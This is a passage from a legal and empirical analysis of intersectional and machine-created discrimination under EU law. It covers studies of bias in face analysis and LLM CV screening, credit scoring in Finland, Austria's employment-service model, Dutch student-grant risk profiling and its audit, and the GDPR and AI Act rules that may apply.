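### Sex and origin in other European tests

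The report's example of a model that marks down only women of Moroccan origin is one possible pattern, and European tests sometimes show the reverse. In *Different names, different discrimination?*, a study of the rental market, estate agents treated women better than men among applicants with Moroccan names, but not among those with Polish names. This interaction disadvantaged men with Moroccan names most. Private landlords, by contrast, discriminated mainly by origin, and more strongly the less European a Moroccan name seemed to them.

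*Immigrants and Italian labor market* reports that Italian women received fewer callbacks than German or Albanian men, and that the gap between Italian men and women was often larger than the gap between Italians and immigrants of the same sex. The study also cites research suggesting that stereotypes about immigrants affect women less than men. If so, an immigrant woman in Italy would face a smaller penalty than the separate penalties for being a woman and being an immigrant added together, although she might still do worse than anyone else.

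### Face analysis in 2018

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known test of a combination in software, and it compared lighter- and darker-skinned men and women. Three commercial programs guessed the sex of people in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Microsoft's program made no mistakes with lighter-skinned men, but it was wrong about 1.7 per cent of lighter-skinned women, 6.0 per cent of darker-skinned men and 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women. If the separate effects of sex and skin colour simply added up, the last figure would be 7.7 per cent. IBM's program did worst of the three, misclassifying 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

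Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent and IBM's to 17 per cent. Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women, 7 per cent of lighter-skinned women and 1 per cent of darker-skinned men. The companies that had faced public criticism improved quickly, which suggests that the problem was fixable and that Amazon had not been looking for it. In 2022 Microsoft decided to withdraw the feature. The figures are now old, and they concern guessing a person's sex, which is a different task from recognising who the person is.

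### CVs scored by language models

Recent experiments test large language models, the programs behind chatbots, as recruiters. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned the candidates' sex and race. In their summary for VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, they report that the models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications.

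The effects do not appear to add up. If they did, Black women would lose as much compared with white women as Black men lose compared with white men, but the reported penalty is for Black men in particular. The differences were about one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired. How much that matters depends on how selective the employer is. If it invites 20 per cent of white men, a gap of 3 points leaves Black men at 17 per cent, which satisfies the American 80 per cent rule of thumb. If it invites only 10 per cent, the same gap leaves Black men at 7 per cent, which fails the rule.

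Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that turn each CV and the job description into a long list of numbers, then rank the CVs by how close their numbers are to those of the job. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, the study used 550 real CVs. The models favoured names associated with white people 85 per cent of the time and names associated with women 11 per cent of the time.

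The models never preferred a Black man's name to a white man's, whereas simply adding the race and gender penalties would have put Black women last. Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025) likewise identifies Black men as the group that some systems disadvantaged most.

One experiment found that models favoured women and the other found that they favoured men, but both found that Black men did badly. The results on sex probably differ partly because one study asked models to score CVs and the other measured how closely CVs matched a job advertisement. An employer cannot tell from either study how its own software behaves, and raising every woman's score would be a poor way to fix a fault that mainly hurts Black men. A Black man who could prove the pattern would have a good case under EU law, at least where his name directly lowered his score,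 because he could compare himself with a white man.

However, both studies use American racial categories, so they do not show how a model treats a Turkish surname in Cologne or a Moroccan one in Utrecht. Neither tested religion, which matters so much in the German results. GPT-4o and its contemporaries are also several generations old, so the method can be applied to newer models more safely than the findings can.

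### A preference for machine-written CVs

All these experiments began with groups that the law already lists. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) looked instead at how applicants write. Many people now use a language model to draft their CV, and many employers use one to read the CVs they receive.

The study used 2,245 CVs written by people before such tools were common, from the same public collection that Wilson and Caliskan used. Each model read a CV with its opening summary removed and wrote a new summary within a set length. The model then compared its summary with the human one and picked the stronger. Since both described the same person, only the wording could make a difference.

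The researchers measured the share of pairs in which a model chose its own text, minus the share in which it chose the other. After they controlled for features such as length, complexity and tone, the larger models scored between 67 and 82 per cent. GPT-4o's score of 82 means that it picked its own version in about 91 pairs out of 100. To test whether the models simply write better, 18 people judged samples of the pairs without knowing who had written what. Where the judges preferred the human text, the three models tested this way still chose their own.

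The term "self-preference" does not quite fit the whole result. When two models' texts competed, GPT-4o preferred those of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to its own. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 hardly favoured its own texts, and only DeepSeek-V3 did so consistently. In the comparison with the human judges, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant. People who had written their own summaries were clearly at a disadvantage, while using a different model from the one judging mattered much less.

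Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on jobs. In each round, five human and five machine versions of the same candidates' CVs competed for four interviews. The machine versions were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting. If the 60 per cent is a relative increase, about 49 per cent of the machine versions and 31 per cent of the human ones got an interview. Real applicants do not compete against machine versions of their own CVs, so the size of this effect in practice is uncertain.

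This is the clearest experimental case so far of a group outside the list of protected grounds, since no ground covers people who write their own CVs. An applicant could leave the group by using the right tool, but she does not know which model the employer uses, or whether it uses one. In Wachter's terms, this opacity has made a changeable characteristic artificially immutable.

The group might still overlap with a protected one. Suppose that 70 per cent of younger applicants and 30 per cent of older ones use the employer's model, and that 49 per cent of users and 31 per cent of non-users get an interview. Then 43.6 per cent of younger applicants and 36.4 per cent of older ones get an interview. Older applicants could claim indirect age discrimination, but with a ratio of 83 per cent their case would be arguable at best. The researchers also worry about unequal access by social class and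 language. Class is not a protected ground in the directives, and language could help a claimant only as a proxy for ethnic origin.

Employers can easily reduce the effect. When Xu and colleagues instructed the models not to consider who had written the text, the score fell from 79 to 30 per cent for LLaMA 3.3, but only from 82 to 61 per cent for GPT-4o. Combining each large model with two small models that had little preference for their own writing, and taking a majority vote, lowered the score to between 23 and 30 per cent for all three large models. A company would do this only if it knew about the problem, and a check by sex or ethnic origin might not reveal it.

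### What people report in surveys

Surveys include people whom experiments leave out, and they cover experiences in everyday life. For the European Commission's *Discrimination in the EU in 2015* (2015), interviewers spoke to 27,718 people in the then 28 member states. Of these, 21 per cent said they had felt discriminated against or harassed in the previous 12 months, 16 per cent on one ground and 5 per cent on several, so nearly a quarter of those who reported discrimination or harassment named more than one ground.

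That quarter does not measure how common intersectional discrimination is, although people often look to it for that. Later surveys in the series asked respondents to name every reason that applied over the past year. A woman whom a landlord rejected in January because of her origin, and whom a colleague harassed in June because of her sex, would be counted under several grounds, although the discrimination was sequential. A woman rejected only because of the combination of her origin and sex might name two grounds, one, or none.

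A longer list of possible answers can also raise the count of "multiple" discrimination without any change in how people are treated. According to the OECD's *The extent and nature of discrimination*, respondents in 2015 could not choose skin colour, social class or physical appearance. In a survey by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), 63 per cent of people of African descent who had experienced discrimination because of their skin colour also named their ethnic or immigrant background. Both answers will often describe one incident, and the Racial Equality Directive treats racial and ethnic origin together.

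*Discrimination in the European Union* (2023), a European Commission survey of 26,404 people, found that 21 per cent reported discrimination, the same share as in 2015. The list of grounds had changed, so the matching figures do not prove that the rate stayed the same. The OECD makes a safer comparison with 2019, when the rate was 15 per cent. In its analysis of the 2023 answers, women from racialised communities, lesbian and bisexual women, and people under 35 were especially likely to report several grounds.

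People who named several grounds were also more likely to say that the latest incident had happened online, while those who named only one more often mentioned work. The directives regulate employers and sellers, but much online abuse comes from private individuals, so changing the *Parris* rule would not help with those incidents.

FRA's *EU-MIDIS Data in Focus Report 5*, based on the agency's first large survey of minorities, found that one in four ethnic-minority or immigrant respondents had felt discriminated against on at least two grounds within a year. The comparable figure for the general population in 2015 was 5 per cent, or a quarter of those who had reported discrimination.

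FRA's latest compilation, *The fundamental rights of young people in the EU* (2026), takes its data on Muslims and people of African descent from interviews in 2021 and 2022. Among people of African descent aged 16 to 24, 43 per cent had experienced discrimination in the year before their interview, and only 3 per cent had reported an incident. Among Muslims, the discrimination rate was 44 per cent for the same age group and 19 per cent for those aged 60 or over.

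The surveys do not clearly show an interaction between youth and religion. In the general population, the OECD puts the share reporting discrimination at about 33 per cent for people under 35 and 16 per cent for those aged 55 or more. The age gap is 25 points among Muslims and 17 in the general population, but in both cases the young are roughly twice as likely as the old to report discrimination. The surveys differ in countries, age bands and questions, so neither comparison could support a legal argument.

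Surveys are more useful for finding unlisted characteristics that people recognise. In 2023, interviewers asked what would put one of two equally qualified candidates at a disadvantage. The most common answer was age (52 per cent), followed by dress or presentation (50 per cent) and general physical appearance, including size and weight (44 per cent). Ethnic origin received 34 per cent and sex 31 per cent. Neither dress nor physical appearance is a protected ground in the directives, and Mr Kaltoft's case concerned weight. These answers are opinions about what employers do, but they show that the public's idea of unfair hiring includes characteristics the legislature did not list.

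### Groups that no test was designed to find

Survey respondents can report only the reasons they suspect for how they were treated. The 40 refused borrowers would have told an interviewer that the bank had turned them down, but few would have called it discrimination. The OECD notes that people tend to under-recognise unfair treatment as discrimination, even when the ground is familiar, and that fewer than half of Europeans say they understand the law well.

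Experiments have a similar limit, because researchers have to choose which detail to vary. Xu and colleagues found their group because earlier research had shown that language models tend to prefer their own writing. Researchers would be unlikely to think of testing people who had recently moved, applied after 10 p.m. and used a particular browser.

With software, though, researchers could test more combinations of features than they can with human employers. Suppose an application has 20 yes-or-no features, each set at random. Any three features divide the applications into eight groups, so 4,000 applications would put about 500 in each group. The same 4,000 would serve for all 1,140 ways to choose three features out of 20. Weichselbaumer needed a year to send 1,474 applications, but a program can score 4,000 in a short time.

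The researchers would then face the same problem of chance as auditors of small subgroups. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 57 of the 1,140 combinations would look suspicious even if the model used none of them. A second batch of applications would remove most of these false alarms, but the researchers must be able to submit thousands of applications and must know that the model records the hour and the browser. If the company retrains the model between the two batches, as the bank did, a group that was real in the first batch may no longer exist in the second.

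## Automated systems that were used on the public

Researchers who test software with invented applications decide beforehand which groups to compare. Systems used on the public produce other evidence, such as complaints, court files and sometimes the scoring rule itself. This evidence shows which people the system grouped together and whether the law recognised that group.

### A refused loan in Finland

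In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, from a sparsely populated rural area, tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. When he asked why, the company first said it did not have to give a reason, then said that a scoring service had rated him statistically. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decisions, reports that Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year and then took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

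The man had no payment defaults, and the company never asked about his income. His score was based on factors such as his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. For each group, the system calculated how many people had a poor credit history and awarded points accordingly. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish-speaking Finns. If he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker, he would have got the loan.

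The tribunal ruled against the company on 21 March 2018, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. The tribunal found "direct multiple discrimination", according to *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. It prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000, to be paid only if the company continued it.

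The tribunal also said that nobody can deduce a person's ability to repay from where he lives, even with statistical methods. This overstates the statistical point, since default rates may well differ between areas. The tribunal's stronger argument was that the company had judged the man by other people's payment records without looking at his own finances.

Svea Ekonomi's country manager replied that no outside body should define a lender's credit criteria. The company announced an appeal but never filed one, so the decision is final. In 2020 Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, cited the decision in a notice reminding banks that they are responsible for their credit decisions even when an outside agency supplies the rating.

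The word "multiple" does not show whether the discrimination was additive or intersectional. Equinet reports that the Ombudsman had asked the tribunal to consider the grounds and "their combined effect". In an invented example, men get 20 points and women 30, Finnish speakers get 20 and Swedish speakers 30, and an applicant needs 50. Age and place of residence are the same for everyone.

| | Finnish speakers | Swedish speakers |
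|---|---|---|
| Men | 40, refused | 50, accepted |
| Women | 50, accepted | 60, accepted |

The points for sex and language are added together, so a Finnish-speaking man scores 20 points less than a Swedish-speaking woman, 10 for his sex and 10 for his language. The company lends to everyone above the cut-off, and only Finnish-speaking men are below it. The discrimination is therefore additive in the score and intersectional in the result. Any system that adds up points and then applies a cut-off can produce this pattern, even if its designer never thought about combinations of characteristics.

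Each ground was decisive on its own, so the man did not need the law to recognise the combination. He could compare himself with an otherwise identical woman or an otherwise identical Swedish speaker, and either comparison showed direct discrimination. The company could have pointed to the Swedish-speaking men who got loans, but the Court of Justice's reasoning in *EB* would have been a good answer. *Parris* would not have barred his claim either.

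He benefited from Finnish law, which lists all four characteristics that defined his group as grounds of discrimination. Of these, the EU directives list only sex for consumer credit. They would not have covered his age or place of residence, and would have covered his mother tongue only as far as a court accepted it as a proxy for ethnic origin.

### The Austrian employment service's model

The Austrian employment service, AMS, began developing a model in 2016 to estimate how likely each job seeker was to find work. Its advisers were to use it throughout the country from January 2021. The judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, lists the ten inputs:

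- age group, sex and group of countries
- education, occupational group and previous career
- health impairment and care duties
- the regional labour market and the length of the current spell with AMS

The Austrian employment algorithm used ten entries about each person to calculate their chance of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period, then classed that chance as high, medium or low. Two people with the same ten entries got the same result even if one was highly motivated and the other was in debt and homeless, because the model did not record motivation, debts or housing. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade press report, education had only three levels, the highest of which was a school diploma.

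VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report, quotes the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, as calling the method "regression calculations". A regression adds up a weight for each entry that applies to a person. The usual version for probabilities then converts the sum, s, with the formula

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A small change in such a formula can turn an additive disadvantage into an intersectional one. Suppose, with invented weights, that everyone starts at 1.0 and the model subtracts 0.2 for being a woman and 0.4 for having care duties. The disadvantage becomes intersectional if the developers apply the second deduction only to women instead of to everyone with care duties.

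| | Care duties count for everyone | Care duties count only for women |
|---|---|---|
| Man without care duties | 1.0 (73%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| Man with care duties | 0.6 (65%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| Woman without care duties | 0.8 (69%) | 0.8 (69%) |
| Woman with care duties | 0.4 (60%) | 0.4 (60%) |

The mother's result is the same in both columns, but the father is 5 percentage points ahead of her in the first and 13 in the second. In the second column a woman with care duties loses 0.6 and a man with them loses nothing, so the model has an interaction of −0.4 on the scale of the sums. A developer might choose that version for accuracy, because in the past records fathers found work as quickly as other men. Mothers' scores would then reflect employers' reluctance to hire them.

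A mother could challenge the second version without a theory of combined grounds, by comparing herself with a father who has the same care duties and the same record. They differ only in sex, and the law has no general justification for direct discrimination. She could not combine two grounds from the directives, because care duties are not a listed ground. Groups like hers, defined by a listed ground and an unlisted characteristic, fall between the three kinds of group in the loan example.

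She would also have to show that the lower score harmed her, which is not obvious because AMS meant to give the most support to the middle class. People in the lowest class could still get 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, PPC Land reports, but not the expensive specialist training. Suppose that the middle class runs from 62 to 70 per cent. The woman without care duties, at 69 per cent, gets more help than the man at 73 because of the deduction for her sex. The mother, at 60 per cent, loses access to the specialist training. The same deduction can therefore help some women and harm others, and a comparison of all women with all men might miss both effects.

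No court has decided whether using sex, age or health in this way was discrimination, because the litigation was about data protection. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the model from the start of 2021, finding that it lacked a sufficient legal basis and amounted to automated decision-making. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside in December 2023 and sent the case back.

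On 1 September 2025 the lower court again decided for AMS, mainly because advisers had to interview each job seeker and could change the result. Eurofound's database entry *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, so the authority could only try an extraordinary one. It adds that the ruling supports continued use of the model. However, AMS had to delete everything connected with the project in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million, and Kopf has said that AMS will not revive it. He thinks a new version would probably use AI.

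### Risk scores for Dutch student grants

The third system had no learned model at all. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch education agency DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents really did so. It used a hand-written rule to decide whom to look at first, and over the years it scored more than 350,000 students. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, print the whole rule:

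risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher ones, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ depends on the student's age and the distance to the parents' address, and is higher for younger students and shorter distances. R₃ adds up to 30 points for certain patterns in the ages that the authorities had on record. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk, and 80 or more as very high. For students aged 21 or 22 with no adjustment, the rule gives these results:

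| Distance to parents | Lowest vocational levels | University |
|---|---|---|
| Same postcode, different house | 126 (very high) | 84 (very high) |
| 2 to 5 km | 78 (high) | 52 (medium) |
| 20 to 50 km | 24 (low) | 16 (very low) |

Two students of the same age who both live 3 kilometres from their parents can be in different classes only because one trains as a carpenter and the other studies law. DUO's staff used these classes to help choose which students to investigate.

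None of the features recorded origin, and the effect on students with a migration background went unnoticed for more than ten years until journalists discovered it. The accountancy firm PwC confirmed their findings, but both had to rely on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Better figures came only when Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied data on the students' countries of birth and origin to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that examines algorithms. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, told parliament that the bias was even more pronounced than the government had thought.

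The government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. It has since repaid fines, according to *State Commission*, a June 2026 article in Cursor, a Dutch university news site. The state commission thinks the government should stop data-driven profiling altogether, and it criticised DUO for not properly examining alternatives to the algorithm. That criticism is relevant to the legal test, because even if preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, a rule that disadvantages an ethnic group must also be necessary. An agency that has not examined other methods will struggle to prove that none would have worked.

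DUO's rule singled out a group that was a proxy for one listed ground, ethnic origin. Many students with parents from outside Europe were in vocational education and lived close to their parents, so the rule selected them more often. These features are less closely linked to ethnic origin than those in the Danish housing law, which would have made direct discrimination harder to establish, and the government admitted only indirect discrimination.

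### How a cluster search works

Algorithm Audit could measure the bias by origin because the statistics office had the data. Most organisations lack such data, partly because data protection law restricts the collection of ethnic data. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom worked at Algorithm Audit, therefore examined the same rule again without using data on origin. They adapted hierarchical bias-aware clustering, which Joanna Misztal-Radecka and Bipin Indurkhya had published in 2021 as a way to find users whom a recommendation system served badly.

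For 2014 they had 214,599 students with a usable score. The search went as follows.

1. They gave the program the type of education, age group and distance band of each student, and one further number, which was 1 if the rule had classed the student as high risk and 0 if not. They kept back a fifth of the students for a test at the end.
2. The program put all the remaining students into one cluster.
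3. It picked the cluster in which the zeros and ones varied most. A cluster in which half the students are high risk varies more than one in which hardly anyone is.
4. It split that cluster in two by similarity. Each half has a centre, made up of its most common type of education, age group and distance band. The program counts on how many features a student differs from each centre and assigns her to the closer one. A vocational student aged 21 who lives 3 kilometres from her parents differs on one feature from a centre of "vocational, 19 to 20, 2 to 5 km" and on all three from "university, 19 to 20, 20 to 50 km".
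5. It kept the split if both halves were large enough, and otherwise left the cluster whole. Then it returned to step 3 until it had no cluster left to try.
6. The researchers assigned the students they had kept back to the nearest centres, and tested whether each cluster's share of high-risk students differed from the share among everyone else.

The published procedure also requires at least one half to have a high-risk rate no lower than that of the cluster it came from. This is always true, because two parts of a group cannot both be below its average, so in practice the minimum cluster size determines where the splitting ends. The researchers tried minimums between 5,000 and 30,000 students and kept the one that separated the clusters best.

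The search ended with three clusters. The researchers estimated the figures in the last column afterwards. Statistics Netherlands had given them the share of students with a non-European background for each of the 160 combinations of education, age and distance, and they averaged those shares over the students in each cluster.

| | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
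| Cluster 1, all at university, mostly living far from home | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Cluster 2, mainly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Cluster 3, mainly in vocational education, living closer to home | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the highest risk scores also had by far the largest share of students with a non-European background. The 2019 data showed a similar pattern across two clusters. In one, the rule classed 46 per cent of students as high risk, and an estimated 36 per cent had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17 and 14 per cent.

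A court would want to know what share of students of each origin the rule classed as high risk, and the table allows a rough estimate. If origin made no further difference inside a cluster, the rule classed about 28 per cent of students with a non-European background as high risk, and 18 per cent of the others. Such a gap between groups of tens of thousands cannot be chance, and it would be a good start for a claim of indirect discrimination.

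### What the search misses

This method is useful to an auditor because it needs no sensitive data, is available as free software, and can propose a group that nobody had in mind. But the Dutch case was an easy test, because the program used the same three features as DUO's rule. That rule gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents, so the program was bound to find them. The information that made this a discrimination case came from the statistics office. Without it, an auditor would have known only that a cluster of 35,042 students had high scores, which would have been a good reason to find out who they were.

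The search also groups people by overall similarity, so it is poor at finding groups like the one in the bank example, where only recent movers who applied late in a particular browser were refused. Suppose the bank records 20 unrelated yes-or-no features, with yes and no equally common for each. Any two of the 40 refused applicants agree on three features and differ on about 8.5 of the other 17, while two applicants chosen at random differ on about 10 of the 20. The refused applicants are therefore hardly more alike than any others, and the program would probably scatter them over several clusters. An auditor would do better to train a decision tree on the bank's refusals, since a tree selects the few features that matter and leaves out the rest.

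Clustering can hide a small group even when its members are similar. If each cluster had to contain at least 200 people, the 40 people the bank refused would share a cluster with at least 160 others. If none of the others were refused, the cluster's refusal rate would be 20 per cent or less, although the rate for the 40 was 100 per cent.

The cluster with the worst rate may not contain most of the people affected. In the students' data, cluster 3 held about 40 per cent of those classed as high risk, while cluster 2, whose rate was unremarkable, held 55 per cent. An agency that corrected its treatment of cluster 3 alone would have left most of the high-risk classifications unchanged.

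Holstege and colleagues tested the program on artificial data with no real differences between groups, and it still found clusters that seemed to do worse because of random variation. The differences vanished when they measured the same clusters on data the program had not seen, so they kept back a fifth of the students for this check. They also required stronger evidence the more clusters they tested, which reduces false alarms but makes small real differences harder to detect.

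When a dataset covers very many people, almost any gap is statistically significant. In the students' data, cluster 2 was only 2 percentage points below the rest, yet the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was about two in a million. A gap can therefore be statistically significant but too small to matter in court. The test is also of little use for assessing a rule like DUO's, because any rule that uses education and distance will give different scores to clusters that differ in education and distance. The question is whether the difference is justified.

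DUO had established whether the grant was proper only for the 3,179 students whose cases its staff had reviewed by hand, so the researchers measured who got a high score, not who got a wrong one. They present the tool as a starting point for human experts and say that it cannot establish unlawful discrimination by itself.

In a replication of Rotterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud, clustering revealed no clear separation in the risk scores. Yet small changes in the inputs or their weights could substantially alter the bias between archetypes, which were typical welfare recipients that the investigators had described beforehand. An auditor who relied on clustering alone might have concluded that the system was unbiased. Comparing described people, as the correspondence tests do, can reveal bias that clustering misses, but only if someone thinks to describe the relevant people.

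### House numbers with a letter

Some Dutch car insurers charged customers more if their house number included a letter. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius take the example from the Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association, which wrote about premiums by region and postcode in 2017. These customers had nothing in common except the form of their address, and most would never have thought to compare their premium with that of someone whose house number had no letter.

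The surcharge could still affect one ethnic group more than others. A letter in an address often marks a flat in a divided house, and such flats are probably more common in some neighbourhoods. To use the Racial Equality Directive, a customer would need to show, for example, that 30 per cent of people of Moroccan origin live at an address with a letter, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. If the figures were 12 and 10 per cent, few courts would see a particular disadvantage. An insurer would not normally hold such data, but a statistics office could produce them, as it did for the students. A similar link with age or disability would not help in a dispute about insurance.

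Unless someone shows a link to a listed ground, the group belongs to the third kind, and the customer has no claim under EU equality law, even if a letter has little to do with driving. Of the four systems whose features are set out above, only this one has no known link to a listed ground. Svea Ekonomi and the Austrian employment service used listed characteristics openly, and DUO's features were a proxy for ethnic origin.

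One in four is not an estimate of how common such groups are. The Finnish Ombudsman's job is to look for discrimination on the grounds in her statute, and the journalists who exposed DUO started from students' surnames, so their investigations found groups that match the listed grounds. A consumers' association found the insurers' surcharge by comparing prices, and no equality body had a reason to look for it.

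## Data protection and AI rules that apply whatever the group

EU equality law does not protect a driver who pays more because his house number contains a letter. Other EU rules on how companies use personal data and AI may help him, since most apply whether or not a person belongs to a protected group.

Suppose Pieter asks a bank in Utrecht for €8,000 to replace his kitchen. A credit agency scores him, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 600 points. His income, debts and payment record alone would give him 630, but the agency's machine-learning model also uses the browser and phone he used to fill in the form. It deducts 15 points for his browser, 10 for his phone model and another 20 for the combination.

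| | Other phones | Pieter's phone model |
|---|---|---|
| Other browsers | 630, accepted | 620, accepted |
| Pieter's browser | 615, accepted | 585, refused |

If the people with this browser and phone are a cross-section of the population by sex, ethnic origin and every other listed ground, Pieter has no claim under the equality directives, because the list of grounds is closed.

### Automated decisions and credit scores

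The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, governs most uses of personal data by companies and public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

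After a lender turned a woman down, the German credit agency SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only calculates scores and that the bank decides. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

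In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not.

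The judgment describes scoring as assigning a person to a group of people with comparable characteristics and predicting that she will behave as they did. This is close to a definition of a machine-created group, and the Court applied Article 22 without asking whether the characteristics were protected. Pieter can therefore rely on Article 22, as Samira could.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person affected invokes the right. A company may still make them if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her put her case to a human being and contest the decision. The preamble also calls for appropriate statistical procedures and for measures against errors and discriminatory effects.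 The grounds of discrimination it lists include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

Pieter could therefore insist that an employee look at his file. But Article 22 does not specify which reasons for a refusal are unacceptable, so the employee could confirm the refusal. The German statute in the SCHUFA case goes a little further. Companies that use scores must show by a recognised statistical method that the data are relevant, and they may not base a score on address data alone. An agency could probably show that browsers are relevant just by producing default rates, and the Wiesbaden court doubted whether the statute was compatible with EU law. Wachter's right to reasonable inferences would also require the agency to explain why a browser is an acceptable basis for refusing a loan.

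Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover decisions over which a person has real influence, which is mainly why the Austrian employment service won its case. A bank could try the same defence, but after SCHUFA it should fail if the bank's employees almost always follow the credit score.

### What an explanation would reveal

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment had found the opposite.

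An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that the woman the company had scored needed the formula, the value the company had given her on each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert thought the company should also list the scores it had calculated in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could check this information.

The EU Court of Justice recognised a genuine right to an explanation, but held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies it. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how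 much she may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally exclude access.

Such an explanation would give Pieter most of what he needs. The agency would have to disclose that it used his browser and phone, and it could add that he would have got the loan if either had been different. He could then apply again from another browser and score 620.

But several such statements can be true at once. If every extra €100 of monthly income adds 5 points, Pieter would also have reached 600 with €300 more a month. An agency that wanted to hide its use of browsers would prefer to tell him about his income. That answer alone would not satisfy the judgment, because it conceals the principles the agency actually applied. But Pieter could not detect this without access to the model.

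Samira would learn less. If the software lowered her score because of her postcode and her career gap, the explanation would mention both but not show that the two together are common among women of Moroccan origin. To claim indirect discrimination she needs figures on many applicants, but an explanation covers only one. The list of scores that the Viennese expert wanted would be more useful to her, but under the judgment an authority or court must weigh any such request against the other applicants' privacy.

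Pieter may also benefit from the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules Member States had to apply from 20 November 2026. Lenders must assess borrowers on their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and a browser does not seem to be one of these. They may not use data from social networks. The directive also forbids credit conditions that discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter, which has an open list, unless objective criteria justify the difference. Pieter could argue that this covers his browser, and the bank would reply that Article 21 was never meant for such things. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this.

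### Bans on social scoring and exploitation

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. Article 5 bans some uses altogether, and two of these bans protect people without reference to the closed list of protected grounds.

The first prohibition is on social scoring, and it binds both companies and public authorities. It covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

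A housing association that used tenants' parking fines to decide who could have a larger flat would probably breach this rule. Pieter's case is harder because he gave the bank his browser and phone data while applying for the loan, so the context is arguably the same. The agency may also have evaluated him only once, rather than over time. His argument would be stronger if it had tracked his phone for months through a games app. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, give the example of a credit agency that decides on housing loans using unrelated personal characteristics. Pieter could cite this example in a complaint, but the agency would answer that, according to its default figures, the characteristics it used are related to the loan.

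Article 5 also prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The system must substantially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A lender that used AI to find people in debt and press expensive loans on them late at night could breach this rule. The rule therefore covers poverty, which no equality directive lists. But a refusal does not distort anyone's behaviour, so the rule does not help Pieter.

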